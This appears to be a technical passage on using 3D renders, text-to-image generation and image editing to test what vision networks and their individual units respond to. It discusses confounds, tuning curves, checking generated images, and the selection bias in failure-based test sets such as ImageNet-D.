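*PUG* used the rendered images in PUG: ImageNet to test classifiers trained on photographs. ResNet-50 correctly classified 81.5% of ImageNet photographs, but only 38.1% of renders in which the camera circled the object and 29.5% of those in which the background changed. Swin, a transformer that processes the image in small windows, was slightly better on photographs (83.6%) and much better on the renders (56.0% and 42.0%).

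The team found no statistically significant correlation between accuracy on photographs and accuracy on any factor. This is only weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because the sample appears to have been small. For camera roll, the correlation was 0.61 with a p-value of 0.08, which implies about nine networks. Leinberger compared a larger group of networks and found a rank correlation of 0.60 between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on a new set of renders.

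Coloured light gave the lowest scores, 13.6% for ResNet-50 and 19.1% for Swin. But the team changed the light only in a scene called "Opera", whereas they changed size, texture and viewpoint on an empty salt flat. The opera house itself may have caused many of the errors. It is also one of the 64 backgrounds, so one could check by comparing these scores with those for the same objects there under the default light.

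PUG: SPAR tests vision-language models, which match images with captions. Given an image of one animal, the models had to choose between captions placing it on the left or the right. Ten models scored between 46.7% and 52.0%, where guessing would give 50%. Training one of them, CLIP, on PUG: AR4T raised its score on an older test of relations and attributes by eight points, but its left–right score rose only from 49.8% to 50.8%.

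The team's claim that these models are not robust to changes of background is harder to accept. The best model named 78% of single animals correctly across all ten backgrounds and 94% on the salt flat alone. But it had to choose among 320 captions in the test with ten backgrounds, one for each combination of animal and background, and only 32 on the salt flat, which is an easier task whatever the background. Offering the same 32 captions in both tests would make the comparison fair.

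### Two experiments with five factors

*Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn and colleagues, 2019) had already used rendered objects to expose vision networks' weakness to unusual viewpoints. Leinberger cites its median failure rates of above 80% for confident classifiers such as Inception-v3 when the object was rotated.

Two theses from the University of Bamberg compare viewpoint with four other factors. Gutbier rendered every combination of 8 scenes, 28 models, 6 materials, 4 light colours, 8 viewpoints and fog on or off, for a total of 86,016 images. Leinberger started with a plain front view of about 160 objects and changed one factor at a time, for 21 settings and about 3,360 images. The table shows the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the easiest and hardest setting of each factor. DINOv2-L is a large transformer trained on unlabelled images.

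| Factor | Gutbier, ConvNeXt-Large | Leinberger, DINOv2-L | Leinberger, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint | 34 | 25.6 | 16.7 |
| Material | 24 | 21.3 | 15.6 |
| Background | 10 | 7.5 | 14.4 |
| Light colour | 5 | 4.4 | 11.3 |
| Fog | 4 | 1.9 | 0.6 |

The order is the same for all three networks, but it partly reflects the settings the experimenters chose. Gutbier's hardest material was a black-and-white checkerboard and Leinberger's was glass for DINOv2-L. If the experimenters had used only wood and brushed metal, material would have mattered less, and thicker fog might have mattered more.

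The smaller differences in Leinberger's experiment are also uncertain. With 160 images per setting, an accuracy of 44% has a standard error of about 4 points. The usual margin Leinberger gives, 1.5 points, fits the whole set of images better than a single setting. For DINOv2-L, the fog effect is three extra correct answers. Even if fog had caused no new errors, a sign test on those three images would give a p-value of 0.25. But the drop from 43.8% in front views to 18.1% in views from above is far too large to be due to chance.

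It is less clear how much of that drop is due to a weakness in the network. As Leinberger notes, a chair, a table and a dishwasher look much alike from above, so some images may not contain enough information to identify the object. Asking people to identify the objects in the same images would help to separate these two causes.

Fog raised accuracy in both experiments. Gutbier suggests that it hides background clutter and makes the object's outline clearer. If so, fog should help more in a busy city square than in an empty desert, which a fully crossed set can test. Fog is hard to isolate as a factor, though, because its appearance depended on the lighting. The same density setting barely veiled the object in some scenes and almost hid it in others.

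#### A texture effect that was probably a viewpoint effect

Leinberger also rendered the objects in plain plastic in nine colours, from all five viewpoints. The colour made little difference to DINOv2-L's score, which ranged from 29.7% to 31.8%. The model scored 48.1% with the original textures, and Leinberger concluded that removing the texture lowered the score by about 17 points.

This conclusion is probably wrong. In the first experiment, DINOv2-L scored 43.8% on original textures seen from the front, but only 32.6% when averaged over the same five viewpoints, which is close to its score on plastic. DINOv3-L and ResNet-50 show the same pattern. The 48.1% seems to come from front views alone, so the comparison changes viewpoint along with texture. Gutbier's figures are a better guide because every material appeared in the same views. ConvNeXt-Large scored 49% with original materials, 42%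 with yellow car paint and 38% with plain white, so texture seems to matter there, but only by 7 to 11 points.

#### Reading the same images at different places

Leinberger measured accuracy in up to three ways. The first uses the network's own class scores, called logits. The second, the nearest-neighbour method, uses the embedding, which is the vector a network produces just before those scores. It predicts the class from the labels of the ImageNet photographs with the most similar embeddings. The third, a linear probe, is a new classifier trained on the embeddings.

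For a version of CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet, the three methods gave 25.9%, 25.7% and 28.8%, so the choice made little difference. Without fine-tuning, a CLIP model of the same size scored only 8.6% with nearest neighbours, though its embeddings may still have contained the information in a form that this method could not use. All of these measurements pool the whole embedding, so finding out which units changed requires examining them one by one.

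### Drawing a tuning curve for one unit

Neuroscientists use the term tuning curve for a graph of a cell's response against one property of the stimulus, such as the angle of a bar. The same graph works for a unit in a vision network. To test a supposed wolf detector, one could render ten wolf models every 30 degrees around a full circle, in several scenes, and average the activations over scenes for each model and angle. The tuning curve is then

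T(θ) = (1/N) × Σₒ aₒ(θ),

where aₒ(θ) is the average for model o at angle θ and N is the number of models. The error bar at each angle should come from the spread between models, s(θ)/√N, rather than between individual renders.

Plotting a thin line for each 3D model as well as the average helps. If the unit prefers the front of five wolves and the back of the other five, the average may be flat even though no single wolf's line is. The average can also be flat because the artists who built the models chose different forward directions, so the models should face the same way before rendering.

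A curve that varies one parameter may also miss how its effect depends on another. Qiu and Yuille's sofa test found such an interaction, though it measured a detection score rather than an activation. With the camera at an elevation of 0 degrees, a horizontal angle of 270 degrees gave the lowest score, 0.32, but at an elevation of 60 degrees the same angle gave the highest, 0.65.

#### When a flat curve means invariance

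A flat curve could mean that the unit detects wolves from every angle, or that wolves don't affect its activation. The invented activations below show why the test needs control images.

| Unit | Wolf, front | Wolf, side | Wolf, back | Dog, every view | Strongest photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Unit A responds more strongly to wolves than to dogs, even as the viewpoint changes. Unit B doesn't respond to any of the renders, though it does respond to some photographs. It may detect something the renders don't contain, such as bow ties. Unit C responds equally to every render, perhaps because they all show the same salt flat. Rendering the scene without an animal would test this.

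One way to put a number on invariance is to take the difference between wolf and dog at each angle, D(θ), and divide its smallest value by its largest:

invariance = min D(θ) / max D(θ).

For unit A, the ratio is 6/7, or about 0.86. For units B and C it is 0/0, which is rightly undefined because they have no preference for wolves that could persist when the viewpoint changes. With noisy data, the ratio is worth reporting only if the largest difference is clearly above zero.

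A curve for light works the same way, except that the experimenter should also render the empty scene at each light setting, because changing the light changes the whole picture. If the activation follows the same curve with and without the wolf, the unit is responding to the brightness or colour of the scene.

#### Invariance in a whole layer

A layer's activations form a vector, which can shift when a factor changes. *PUG* compared these shifts across objects in the embeddings of nine vision-language models. For example, it compared the shift when a penguin moved from a village square to a restaurant with the shift when a cat made the same move. *PUG* measured the cosine of the angle between the two shifts, which is 1 when they point the same way. The cosine averaged 0.78 for changes of background, 0.15 for texture and 0.06 for size.

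A cosine doesn't measure the length of the shifts, so a value near zero can mean either that the embedding hardly moves or that it moves a long way in a different direction for each object. Leinberger uses the same formula but treats a low score as a sign of invariance. When fine-tuning DINOv2-L on ImageNet raised its background score from 0.41 to 0.91, Leinberger concluded that fine-tuning had destroyed the network's invariance. The score can't establish this, because backgrounds may only have started to shift the embeddings of all objects in the same direction.

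This could also explain a result that troubled Leinberger. The original DINOv2-L had a camera score of only 0.11, yet changing the viewpoint cut its accuracy by up to 25.6 points. Both results are possible if a new viewpoint moves each object's embedding a long way, but in a different direction for each object. To measure invariance, one could divide the average length of the shift by the average distance between the embeddings of different objects seen from the same viewpoint. A result near zero would mean that viewpoint hardly affects that layer's embeddings.

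### Confounds that come from rendering

#### Too few models

PUG: Animals has 3,072 images of a wolf, but they all show the same 3D model. Testing a claim about wolves requires more wolf models, preferably by different artists. Changing the fur on a single model adds some variety but leaves its shape the same. The set is better suited to testing how a network responds to snow, since it shows all 70 animals in both a snow scene and a grass scene, although the two scenes may differ in more than the ground.

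#### Objects that float or have the wrong size

When the program resizes an object around its centre, the object's base may sink into the ground or hang above it. A unit could respond to the missing contact shadow of a floating object. The program should put the object's lowest point back on the ground after every change in size or pose. A person should also look at one plain picture of each model.

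Positioning the camera so that every object fills a similar part of the frame is useful for comparing shapes, but it can make a banana look as large as a desk if nothing nearby shows the scale. For a unit whose response might depend on size, it would help to render a second series with realistic object sizes and a fixed camera distance.

#### Lighting that belongs to the scene

Ready-made scenes come with their own lights, so changing the background often changes the lighting too. Leinberger's basement scene had dim artificial light, while the living room scene had both lamps and daylight. The experimenter can replace the built-in lights with the same lamps in every scene. If that looks unnatural, they can use the mask to measure the object's average brightness in each picture, and check whether brightness explains the activations just as well as the background does.

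#### The same background every time

A unit's viewpoint curve measured on the salt flat of PUG: ImageNet might look quite different in a forest. Measuring the curve in several scenes shows whether it depends on the scene, and rendering the scenes without the object shows how much of the activation comes from the background alone.

As in the sofa test, moving the camera also changes what is behind the object. Rotating the object keeps the background fixed, but the light then falls on a different side of it. *PUG* tested both methods at the same six horizontal angles. ResNet-50 scored 38.1% when the camera moved and 38.0% when the object turned, and Swin scored 56.0% and 56.9%. The choice made almost no difference to average accuracy on a plain salt flat. It could matter more in a cluttered scene or for a single unit, and running both versions takes little extra work.

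#### More or less of the object in view

A wolf covers more of the picture from the side than from the front, and this alone can produce a tuning curve. Suppose a channel outputs 10 wherever there is fur and 0 elsewhere, on a 13-by-13 map. If the wolf covers 60 of the 169 positions from the side and 25 from the front, the channel's average is 3.6 from the side and 1.5 from the front. The channel appears tuned to side views, although it responds to fur the same way in both.

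Using the maximum over positions, or the average inside the mask, removes the difference in this example. Another option is to move the camera until the wolf covers the same area in every view. Area shrinks roughly with the square of distance, so the front view would need the camera at √(25/60) ≈ 0.65 times the original distance. Moving the camera also changes the perspective and hides more of the background, so it is better to render the series both with and without this adjustment. If the curve keeps its shape in both, the visible area is unlikely to be the cause.

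Scenery can hide part of the object too. *PUG* did not filter out such images and warns that some views may be blocked. A second mask, rendered with the scenery switched off, shows how many pixels the object would cover with nothing in front of it. The experimenter can then drop any image in which the hidden share of the object exceeds a limit set before looking at the activations.

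## Generating concept images from text

Prompts control generated images only loosely, so most of the effort goes into limiting what appears besides the intended concept and checking the results.

### From a concept name to a set of images

Suppose the photographs that activate a unit most strongly all show zebras. The unit may respond to zebras, to black-and-white stripes, to anything shaped like a horse, or to dry grassland. Generating a hundred images from the prompt "a photo of a zebra", each with a different random seed, would do little to separate these explanations, because most of the images would probably show a striped animal on a savanna.

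A template such as "a photo of [subject] in [setting], seen from [angle], in [light]" works better than a prompt that names only the subject. Four settings (savanna, snowy field, city street and barn), two angles and two kinds of light give 16 prompts for each subject. With five seeds per prompt, each subject gets 80 images. Naming the setting also makes the generator less likely to produce a typical one, such as savanna for a zebra.

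Using the same five seeds for "zebra" and "horse" in otherwise identical prompts makes the images somewhat more alike, so the experimenter can compare them in pairs. Changing a word can still change the layout, though. Each of the 16 prompts should have its own five seeds, because reusing the same five noise patterns would repeat their quirks across the whole set.

It is best to write the rejection rule before generating any images. A checking prompt in *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable* (2026) rejects an image if the target is missing, the wrong object appears or the boundaries are unclear. For the zebra test, the rule could also reject images that contain people or other animals. It shouldn't require visible stripes, since zebras in silhouette are valid examples and help to separate responses to the animal from responses to its stripes.

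Rejecting images can unbalance the design. If 22 of the 80 horse images contain a rider, and 15 of those are street scenes, dropping them leaves only five horses on streets, compared with up to 20 zebras. The experimenter should replace each rejected image with one from the same prompt and a new seed, and report how many images each subject lost in each setting and why. When a setting loses 15 images out of 20, the remaining five may also be unusual.

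### Near-miss concepts

A near-miss concept shares some but not all of the target's properties. If the target is a zebra, a horse shares its shape and striped fabric shares its pattern. Adding plain fabric, which shares neither, completes a crossed design. The activations below are invented.

| | Striped | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| Horse-shaped animal | 9 (zebra) | 2 (horse) |
| Fabric | 7 | 1 |

The unit responds mostly to stripes, which raise its response by 6 even on fabric. An experimenter who compared zebras only with horses would see responses of 9 and 2 and wrongly conclude that the unit detects zebras.

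Hoang, Vu and Thai (2024), in *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery*, automated the choice of near misses. Their method first collects photographs that strongly activate a unit, keeps a group that look alike, and has GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images, name what they share. It then tests the name in four steps:

1. Another language model, LLaMA 2, names a broader category for the concept and five siblings, meaning other members of that category. For "golden retriever", the category could be "dog" and one sibling "pembroke".
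2. For each sibling, LLaMA 2 writes two pairs of captions. One caption in each pair includes the concept and leaves out the sibling, and the other does the reverse.
3. A diffusion model makes five images from each caption, which gives 5 × 2 × 5 = 50 images with the concept and 50 without it.
4. The score is the share of the 2,500 possible pairs in which the image with the concept gives the higher activation. A unit that ignores the concept should score about 0.5.

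Comparing a concept with a close relative makes the test stricter, as with the wolf and the dog. If a unit detects golden retrievers, the wrong name "pembroke" could score well when compared with cats and horses, but it should score badly when compared with other dog breeds.

GPT-4V had labelled one unit in a CLIP network "nfl team merchandise", and the score for that unit was 0.984. But the unit might be responding to helmets, or to objects on display, because one football caption describes a collector's helmet while a tennis caption describes a player wearing an outfit. A caption template that changed only the sport would have been a better test.

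LLaMA 2 also made two kinds of mistake. It sometimes chose too broad a category, such as "cars" instead of "sedans of a particular colour" for "red sedans". It also chose siblings that overlapped with the concept, such as "rectangles" for "lines". Hoang and colleagues reduced both problems by putting examples in the prompt.

The naming step produced interpretable names for 99 of the first 100 output units of a ResNet-50, compared with 11 for an earlier method. But it gave the same name, "sharks", to the units for great white sharks, tiger sharks and hammerheads. The sibling test would probably not catch this, because all three units should respond more to sharks than to rays or dolphins. The test can show that a name is wrong or too narrow, but to find out whether "sharks" is too broad, the experimenter also has to compare different kinds of shark.

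None of the four steps checks that the images match their captions, which matters because generators make several kinds of mistake.

### Prompts that generators don't follow

Current text-to-image models handle simple prompts well. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) reports that scores on GenEval, an older test with prompts for a few objects, have risen from 0.61 in 2023 to about 0.90. On its own 801 very hard prompts, the best model, Nano Banana Pro, met every requirement only 23.9% of the time. Most concept prompts are closer to the simple prompts, but prompts for control images can be harder than those for the concept itself.

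An image generator asked for a horse wearing a striped blanket, as a control for the zebra unit, may put the stripes on the horse and produce a zebra instead. *FineGRAIN* (2025) tests for this fault with prompts such as a red sheep driving a white car. In general, errors become more likely as a prompt sets more requirements. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on attributes such as colour and relations such as position. FLUX.2-dev, the best at meeting a single requirement, did so in 76.3% of images, but met two together in only 50.1%. Some of these failures were missing or extra objects rather than misplaced attributes.

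Prompts such as "a beach without a surfboard" often produce the thing they exclude. In *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026) had people judge images from two open models, FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512. The excluded concept was still visible in 87.3% of them. Elfatairy and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 85.0% for prompts like "a red cup" to 31.3% for prompts like "a non-red cup". Some of that 31.3% is probably luck, because a model that ignores the negation will sometimes produce another colour anyway. It is safer to describe only what should be there, such as a blue cup or an empty beach.

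Image generators are also unreliable at producing the requested number of objects. *NumBench* (Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues, 2026) tested nine systems, some of them several years old, on 243 prompts that each asked for fewer than ten objects. No system scored above 0.67, where 1 means every count is right. Some images had the right total but the wrong split, such as five kittens with the wrong numbers of ginger and grey ones.

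Changing the number of objects in a prompt can also change their size and arrangement. In *Same Layout, Different Count* (2026), Qwen-Image drew smaller objects as the requested number rose from 2 to 8. When the prompt specified 12 to 30 objects, 34% of its images were complete grids, compared with 14% or less for three other models. A unit that seems to respond to number might therefore be responding to object size or regular arrangement.

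Drawing the scene with code may get counts right more often. GPT-6 Astra, a language model, drew each scene by writing a web page. In the *GenOlympiad* category for quantities and precise measurements, it met every requirement in 40.8% of tasks, compared with 17.1% for Nano Banana Pro. However, its drawings were less attractive and may widen the domain gap.

The generator cannot draw some concepts correctly. *Architecture inside the mirage* (2026) examined 600 images of architectural styles and building elements from five systems. No system was more than 52% accurate, and the average was about 42%. Stöckl (2022), in *Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion*, found problems with very specific concepts, and *Hypernymy Understanding Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models via WordNet Hierarchy* (2023) suggests that badly drawn concepts may be rare in the training captions.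 If a unit doesn't respond to a generated Gothic vault, the image may be inaccurate, so it makes sense to compare a few of the images with photographs before interpreting the result.

### Things the prompt didn't mention

Generators also add things the prompt didn't mention. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) gives the examples of a bowl of apples that also contains oranges and a horse that consistently appears with a rider. The rider could spoil the zebra test because people rarely ride zebras, so a unit whose activation falls whenever a person is in view would appear selective for zebras over horses. Backgrounds can cause the same problem, as when an image of a surfboard also shows a beach.

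Specifying an unusual background doesn't always solve this. *DOS* (2025) links some failures to combinations that are rare in training captions. Crabs and octopuses, which share a habitat, appeared together in 0.914% of the captions that mentioned either animal, compared with 0.029% for giraffes and dolphins. Zebras in snow are probably rare in captions too, so prompts for them may produce more rejected images.

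The experimenter can run an object detector over every image and compare the other objects that appear with zebras to those that appear with horses, which can reveal differences nobody thought to look for. *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (2024) audited a generated version of ImageNet in this way, using 100 images per prompt, and found classes whose images didn't match their labels.

Some systems rewrite the prompt before drawing the image. Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *WeGenBench* that this can add text that the user didn't request, particularly in commercial models such as GPT-Image-2. Commercial models may also change without notice, and neither GPT-Image-1.5 nor Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image lets users set the seed. Open-weight models therefore suit this work better. Gautam and colleagues found that those two commercial models were over three times as sensitive to negation as the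 open ones, but this matters little if the experimenter avoids negation in prompts.

Each generator also has its own visual style. *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) found that a classifier could distinguish images from four open models. Words such as "hazy" and "dreamy" were typical of descriptions of HunyuanImage's pictures, and "dark" and "moody" of Qwen-Image's. The zebras and horses should therefore come from the same model, so that style isn't a confound. Repeating the test with a second model shows whether the result depends on the first one's style.

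A single model may still use different styles for different subjects, such as golden evening light for zebras but not for horses. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) measured unrequested styles by having a vision-language model answer four yes/no questions about every image. The same method could compare how often golden evening light appears in the zebra and horse images.

### Checking what each image shows

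People can check a few hundred images. Gautam and colleagues showed their annotators only the image and a short phrase, such as "lit lamp", so that the full prompt would not influence them. In a test of a unit, annotators shouldn't see its activations either. Annotators also disagree. Elfatairy and colleagues had three people label each of 600 images and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, scaled so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. The kappa between one person's labels and the majority of the other two was 65.6.

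A question-answering model can check thousands of images, but its answers depend on how the questions are worded. The table shows how well Qwen3-VL-32B, the best such model in the same study, agreed with the majority of the three people.

| Form of question | Kappa |
|---|---|
| One question about the whole prompt | 48.2 |
| One question per object, attribute or relation | 74.3 |
| The same, with negated wording ("is the bench non-wooden?") | 66.5 |

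It is better to ask "Is there a zebra?", "Is there a person?" and "Is the ground covered in snow?" separately. Hu and colleagues found that simple yes/no checks agreed with people 94.7% of the time, and that asking three times and taking the majority raised this only to 95.3%. For counts, their program first draws a box around each object.

An automatic checker can also reject good images. *EPIC* (2026) re-examined 227 images that GenEval's original checker had marked as wrong, and GPT-5.5 classified 190 of them (83.7%) as meeting the requirements. People should therefore look at a sample of the rejected images as well as the accepted ones.

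The cheapest check is an image–text similarity score. CLIP turns an image into a vector v and a caption into a vector t, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

s = (v · t) / (‖v‖ × ‖t‖).

Scoring images with CLIP can help find those that have nothing to do with the prompt, but it misses finer errors. Liang and colleagues show that CLIP can give a high score to an image in which two subjects have swapped colours. Gautam and colleagues compared images from prompts that included a concept with images from prompts that excluded it. CLIP's scores for the concept differed by at most 0.004 on average, while a question-answering model's scores differed by 0.09 to 0.16. Some of those images differed very little, but the question-answering model still detected much more of the difference.

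#### Why CLIP shouldn't choose the images for a test of CLIP

Filtering the generated images with CLIP is circular if the unit under test belongs to CLIP. Suppose the unit responds only to stripes. Out of 100 generated zebras, 70 have clear stripes and give an activation of 10, while the other 30 are backlit or far away and give 0. The average is 7, and the 30 zeros are good evidence that the unit doesn't detect zebras as such, but a CLIP filter might discard those 30 images.

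CLIP's similarity to "a photo of a zebra" probably depends on stripes too, partly through this unit. A strict threshold on this similarity could remove most of the 30 backlit or distant zebras. If it removes all of them, the average rises to 10 and every remaining zebra activates the unit, because the filter has discarded the images that count against the zebra hypothesis.

A question-answering model isn't necessarily independent either. LLaVA, for example, uses CLIP's image encoder. When testing CLIP, it is safer to have people check the images, or at least a random sample taken before any filtering.

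### ImageNet-D and images chosen because networks fail

Researchers can instead keep the images that networks get wrong. *ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) combined 113 kinds of object with the 547 scenes, textures and materials on Bau and colleagues' list, using prompts such as "a backpack in the wheat field". CLIP ViT-L/14, a large version of CLIP, correctly classified 95.8% of the images with varied backgrounds, 94.0% with varied textures and 93.8% with varied materials.

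To make a harder test, Zhang and colleagues kept only the images that four networks all misclassified: this CLIP network, two other versions of CLIP and a ResNet-50. People then removed poor-quality images and those that didn't show the intended object, which left 4,835. Zhang and colleagues also applied the four-network selection to ordinary ImageNet photographs. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of three networks not used in the selection.

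| Network | All ImageNet photographs | Selected photographs | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.0 | 11.1 | 21.9 |
| LLaVA | 79.3 | 41.4 | 49.7 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8 | 65.2 | 72.0 |

The low scores come mainly from the selection, which reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs even further. CLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy of 21.9% is therefore not a general estimate of how well it handles unusual backgrounds, textures and materials. On the full set, the larger CLIP model failed on only about 4% to 6% of images.

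Selecting only failures also hides differences between concepts. Suppose a network misclassifies 100 of 1,000 images of objects in swimming pools and 10 of 1,000 in wheat fields. If the experimenter keeps only the errors, the network's accuracy is zero for both backgrounds, although pools caused ten times as many errors.

Keeping only the images that networks fail on also concentrates the generator's mistakes. If 20 of 1,000 images don't show the intended object, and networks fail on those 20 and on 30 images that do show it, faulty images are 2% of the full set but 40% of the failures. This is why the human check was so important for ImageNet-D.

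ImageNet-D works well as the hard test set Zhang and colleagues wanted, and it can also suggest hypotheses. In one image, for example, CLIP labelled a bench in a swimming pool as swimming trunks. Finding out how often pools cause such errors would require generating images of benches in pools and in other places, checking the images without looking at CLIP's answers, and counting its successes as well as its failures.

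## Editing an image to change one thing

An experimenter who compares separate pictures of zebras and horses has to balance settings, riders and lighting across the two sets. Editing a picture of one animal to show the other avoids much of this work, because the unedited parts are the same in both pictures. The two form a matched pair, meant to differ in only one factor.

### Why a matched pair is stronger evidence

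Suppose a unit may respond to bow ties. The experimenter collects n photographs of people wearing one and has an editing model remove it from each. If aᵢ is the activation for photograph i before the edit and bᵢ the activation after it, the paired effect and its standard error are

d̄ = (1/n) × Σᵢ (bᵢ − aᵢ),  SE = s / √n,

where s is the standard deviation of the n differences.

Pairing each picture with an edited copy makes the estimated difference in activation more precise. If activations have a standard deviation of 3, comparing 50 pictures with bow ties to 50 unrelated pictures without them gives a standard error of √(9/50 + 9/50) = 0.6. In a matched pair, the person, pose and room affect both activations similarly. If the correlation between the two activations is 0.9, the variance of their difference is 2 × 9 × (1 − 0.9) = 1.8, and the standard error with 50 pairs falls to √(1.8/50)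 = 0.19. Unpaired sets would need 500 pictures each to reach the same standard error.

Pairing also removes confounds. People in bow ties often wear dinner jackets too, but an edit that removes only the tie leaves the jacket in place.

Like renders of one 3D wolf, edits of the same photograph are not independent samples, so *When Text-to-Image Helps Editing* (2026) clusters its standard errors by source image.

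All of this assumes that the edit changed only the bow tie, and how far that is true depends on the editing method.

### Three ways to edit an image

#### Giving an instruction

An instruction-based editor takes a picture and a sentence such as "remove the bow tie". It typically encodes the picture, then generates a new one from noise, using both the encoded original and the instruction at every denoising step. Because it redraws the whole picture, any part of it can change. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (2026) compared pictures pixel by pixel before and after edits by Qwen-Image-Edit and found changes unrelated to the instructions, including to a woman's appearance. Specifying which area to edit helps preserve the rest. In *Balancing Preservation and Modification* (2025), guidance from a mask raised the preservation score of InstructPix2Pix, an early editor, from 0.792 to 0.927.

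*ConserveEdit* (2026) points out that errors can build up when an editor works on its own output. To make one version without the bow tie and another without the hat, the experimenter should therefore start from the original photograph both times.

Some properties are hard to edit without changing others. *CompoSET* (2026), a human-reviewed set of single-edit image pairs, leaves out age, gender, emotion, size, lighting, weather and location because its makers couldn't control them cleanly. Rendering seems the better choice for size, lighting and weather.

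#### Repainting a masked region

Repainting, usually called inpainting, confines the new content to a mask M, which is 1 where the picture should change and 0 elsewhere. An encoder E compresses the photograph x, the diffusion model fills the masked part to fit a prompt such as "a plain white shirt", and a decoder D expands the result:

x̃ = D(reverse diffusion(E(x), M)).

Repainting part of an image with a diffusion model also changes the rest of it. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, point out that the decoder redraws every pixel, even where the diffusion model kept the compressed image exactly. The background loses some of its finest detail. Encoding and decoding without repainting reproduced 97.3% of the shift in the background's frequency content. Networks can be very sensitive to these changes. One trained to detect generated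 images labelled 91% of real photographs as fake after they had only been encoded and decoded.

The experimenter can copy the original pixels back wherever M is 0:

x′ = M × x̃ + (1 − M) × x.

This makes the background identical in both versions, but the repainted patch still looks like decoder output and may have a visible seam. *ConserveEdit* notes that replacing a lamp should also change its shadow and reflection, which may lie outside the lamp's outline. A mask that fits the lamp tightly can leave these unchanged, but a larger mask gives the model more room to change other things.

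#### Redrawing from a depth or edge map

A depth map records the distance to the surface at each pixel, and an edge map records outlines. The experimenter computes one of these maps from a photograph and feeds it to the diffusion model through an extra network called a ControlNet, together with a prompt. The new picture roughly keeps the photograph's shapes and layout, while its colours, textures and lighting come from the prompt and the noise.

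A model can generate both a zebra and a plain horse in the same pose from one depth map of a zebra. An edge map would include the outlines of the stripes, which might then appear on the horse. Both versions should be generated from the map, because comparing a generated horse with the original photograph of the zebra would add the domain gap between generated and real images to the difference between the animals.

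| Method | Holds fixed | Lets drift |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | nothing strictly; usually most of the scene | details anywhere in the picture |
| Repainting a mask | the background, if the original pixels are copied back | everything inside the mask; fine detail outside it if they aren't |
| Depth or edge map | approximate shape and layout | colour, texture, lighting, identity |

Letting the rest of an image drift can also be useful. Rong, Conwell and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling core, interpretable image properties underlying model-brain similarity with generative models*, used diffusion models to keep one property of a picture, such as its edges, background or meaning, and vary the rest. They measured how closely AlexNet's activations matched human brain responses. For high-level visual areas, but not early ones, the match stayed stable as long as the pictures kept their meaning,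 even when their structure changed a lot. The same design could test a unit. If its activation persists through every change except the loss of stripes, stripes are a good candidate for what it responds to.

### Rendering the shape and generating the appearance

Repasky, Dick and Abbasnejad (2024), in *BLURD*, combined the control of 3D rendering with the realistic look of a diffusion model to make portraits of people:

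1. A script sets the factors in a scene in Blender, a 3D graphics program. The released images vary nine, including age, hair colour, shirt colour, background and camera angle.
2. Blender renders the scene, which also gives a depth map, a map of the direction each surface faces (a normal map) and a coarse layout of colours.
3. The script writes a prompt from the same factors.
4. Stable Diffusion 1.5 draws the portrait from the prompt. ControlNets supply the two maps and the colours, and the process starts from a noisy copy of the render instead of pure noise.

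Repasky and colleagues made three versions with different amounts of control, and asked people to rate how photographic some of them looked.

| Images | What guides the diffusion model | Realism (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| BLURD 3D | none (plain render) | 2.42 |
| Unleashed | prompt | 4.19 |
| Tempered | prompt, depth and normal maps | not rated |
| Harbinger | prompt, maps, colours and render | 3.98 |
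| CelebA-HQ | none (photographs) | 4.70 |

Full control therefore lowered realism by only 0.21 points. The 3D models still had to be good, because the ControlNets follow the geometry closely, so crude hair and faces led to visible flaws. Weakening the ControlNets reduced both the flaws and the control.

CLIP models named almost every factor more accurately in the Harbinger portraits than in the plain renders. With renders, they often labelled people of every race as Caucasian. Repasky and colleagues see this as a reason to test networks with realistic images. But Stable Diffusion 1.5 encodes its prompts with CLIP's text encoder, so its images of "red hair" may match what CLIP associates with those words. Their segmentation test is better evidence that the portraits are realistic. Networks that outline parts of the face did better on real photographs when trained on the portraits than when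 trained on the renders.

It is less clear that changing one factor changes only one thing in the portrait. Repasky and colleagues used a cosine like the one in *PUG* to compare how CLIP's embeddings shifted when a factor such as hair colour changed. The shifts were very consistent across renders, but noticeably less so in all three diffusion versions. They attribute this difference to the regularity of rendering, but it would also be expected if the diffusion model altered other details along with the hair. To limit such changes, one could generate a single portrait and repaint only the hair, using the exact mask that Blender provides.

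### Editing photographs through their captions

Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023), in *LANCE*, automated single edits of real photographs to stress-test the image classifiers of the time:

1. A captioning model describes the photograph.
2. A language model changes one part of the caption: the subject, an object, an adjective, the background, or the type of image (from a photo to a painting, for example). A filter rejects changes to the object that the classifier is supposed to name.
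3. The program runs the diffusion process in reverse to find noise that would regenerate the photograph. It then adjusts the vector for an empty prompt at each step until the regenerated picture is close to the original, a technique called null-text inversion.
4. The diffusion model draws the picture again with the new caption, while reusing some of the original's attention maps, which keep the layout in place. This is called prompt-to-prompt editing. Large changes, such as a new background, need less reuse.
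5. A filter based on CLIP discards pictures whose change doesn't match the change in the caption.

The photographs came from 15 ImageNet classes. The "reconstructed" pictures in the table went through the same process with the caption unchanged. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Network | Original | Reconstructed | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9 | 79.9 | 74.0 |
| ViT-B | 85.4 | 85.4 | 79.0 |
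| ConvNeXt | 85.4 | 85.2 | 81.2 |
| CLIP | 56.3 | 55.9 | 48.3 |

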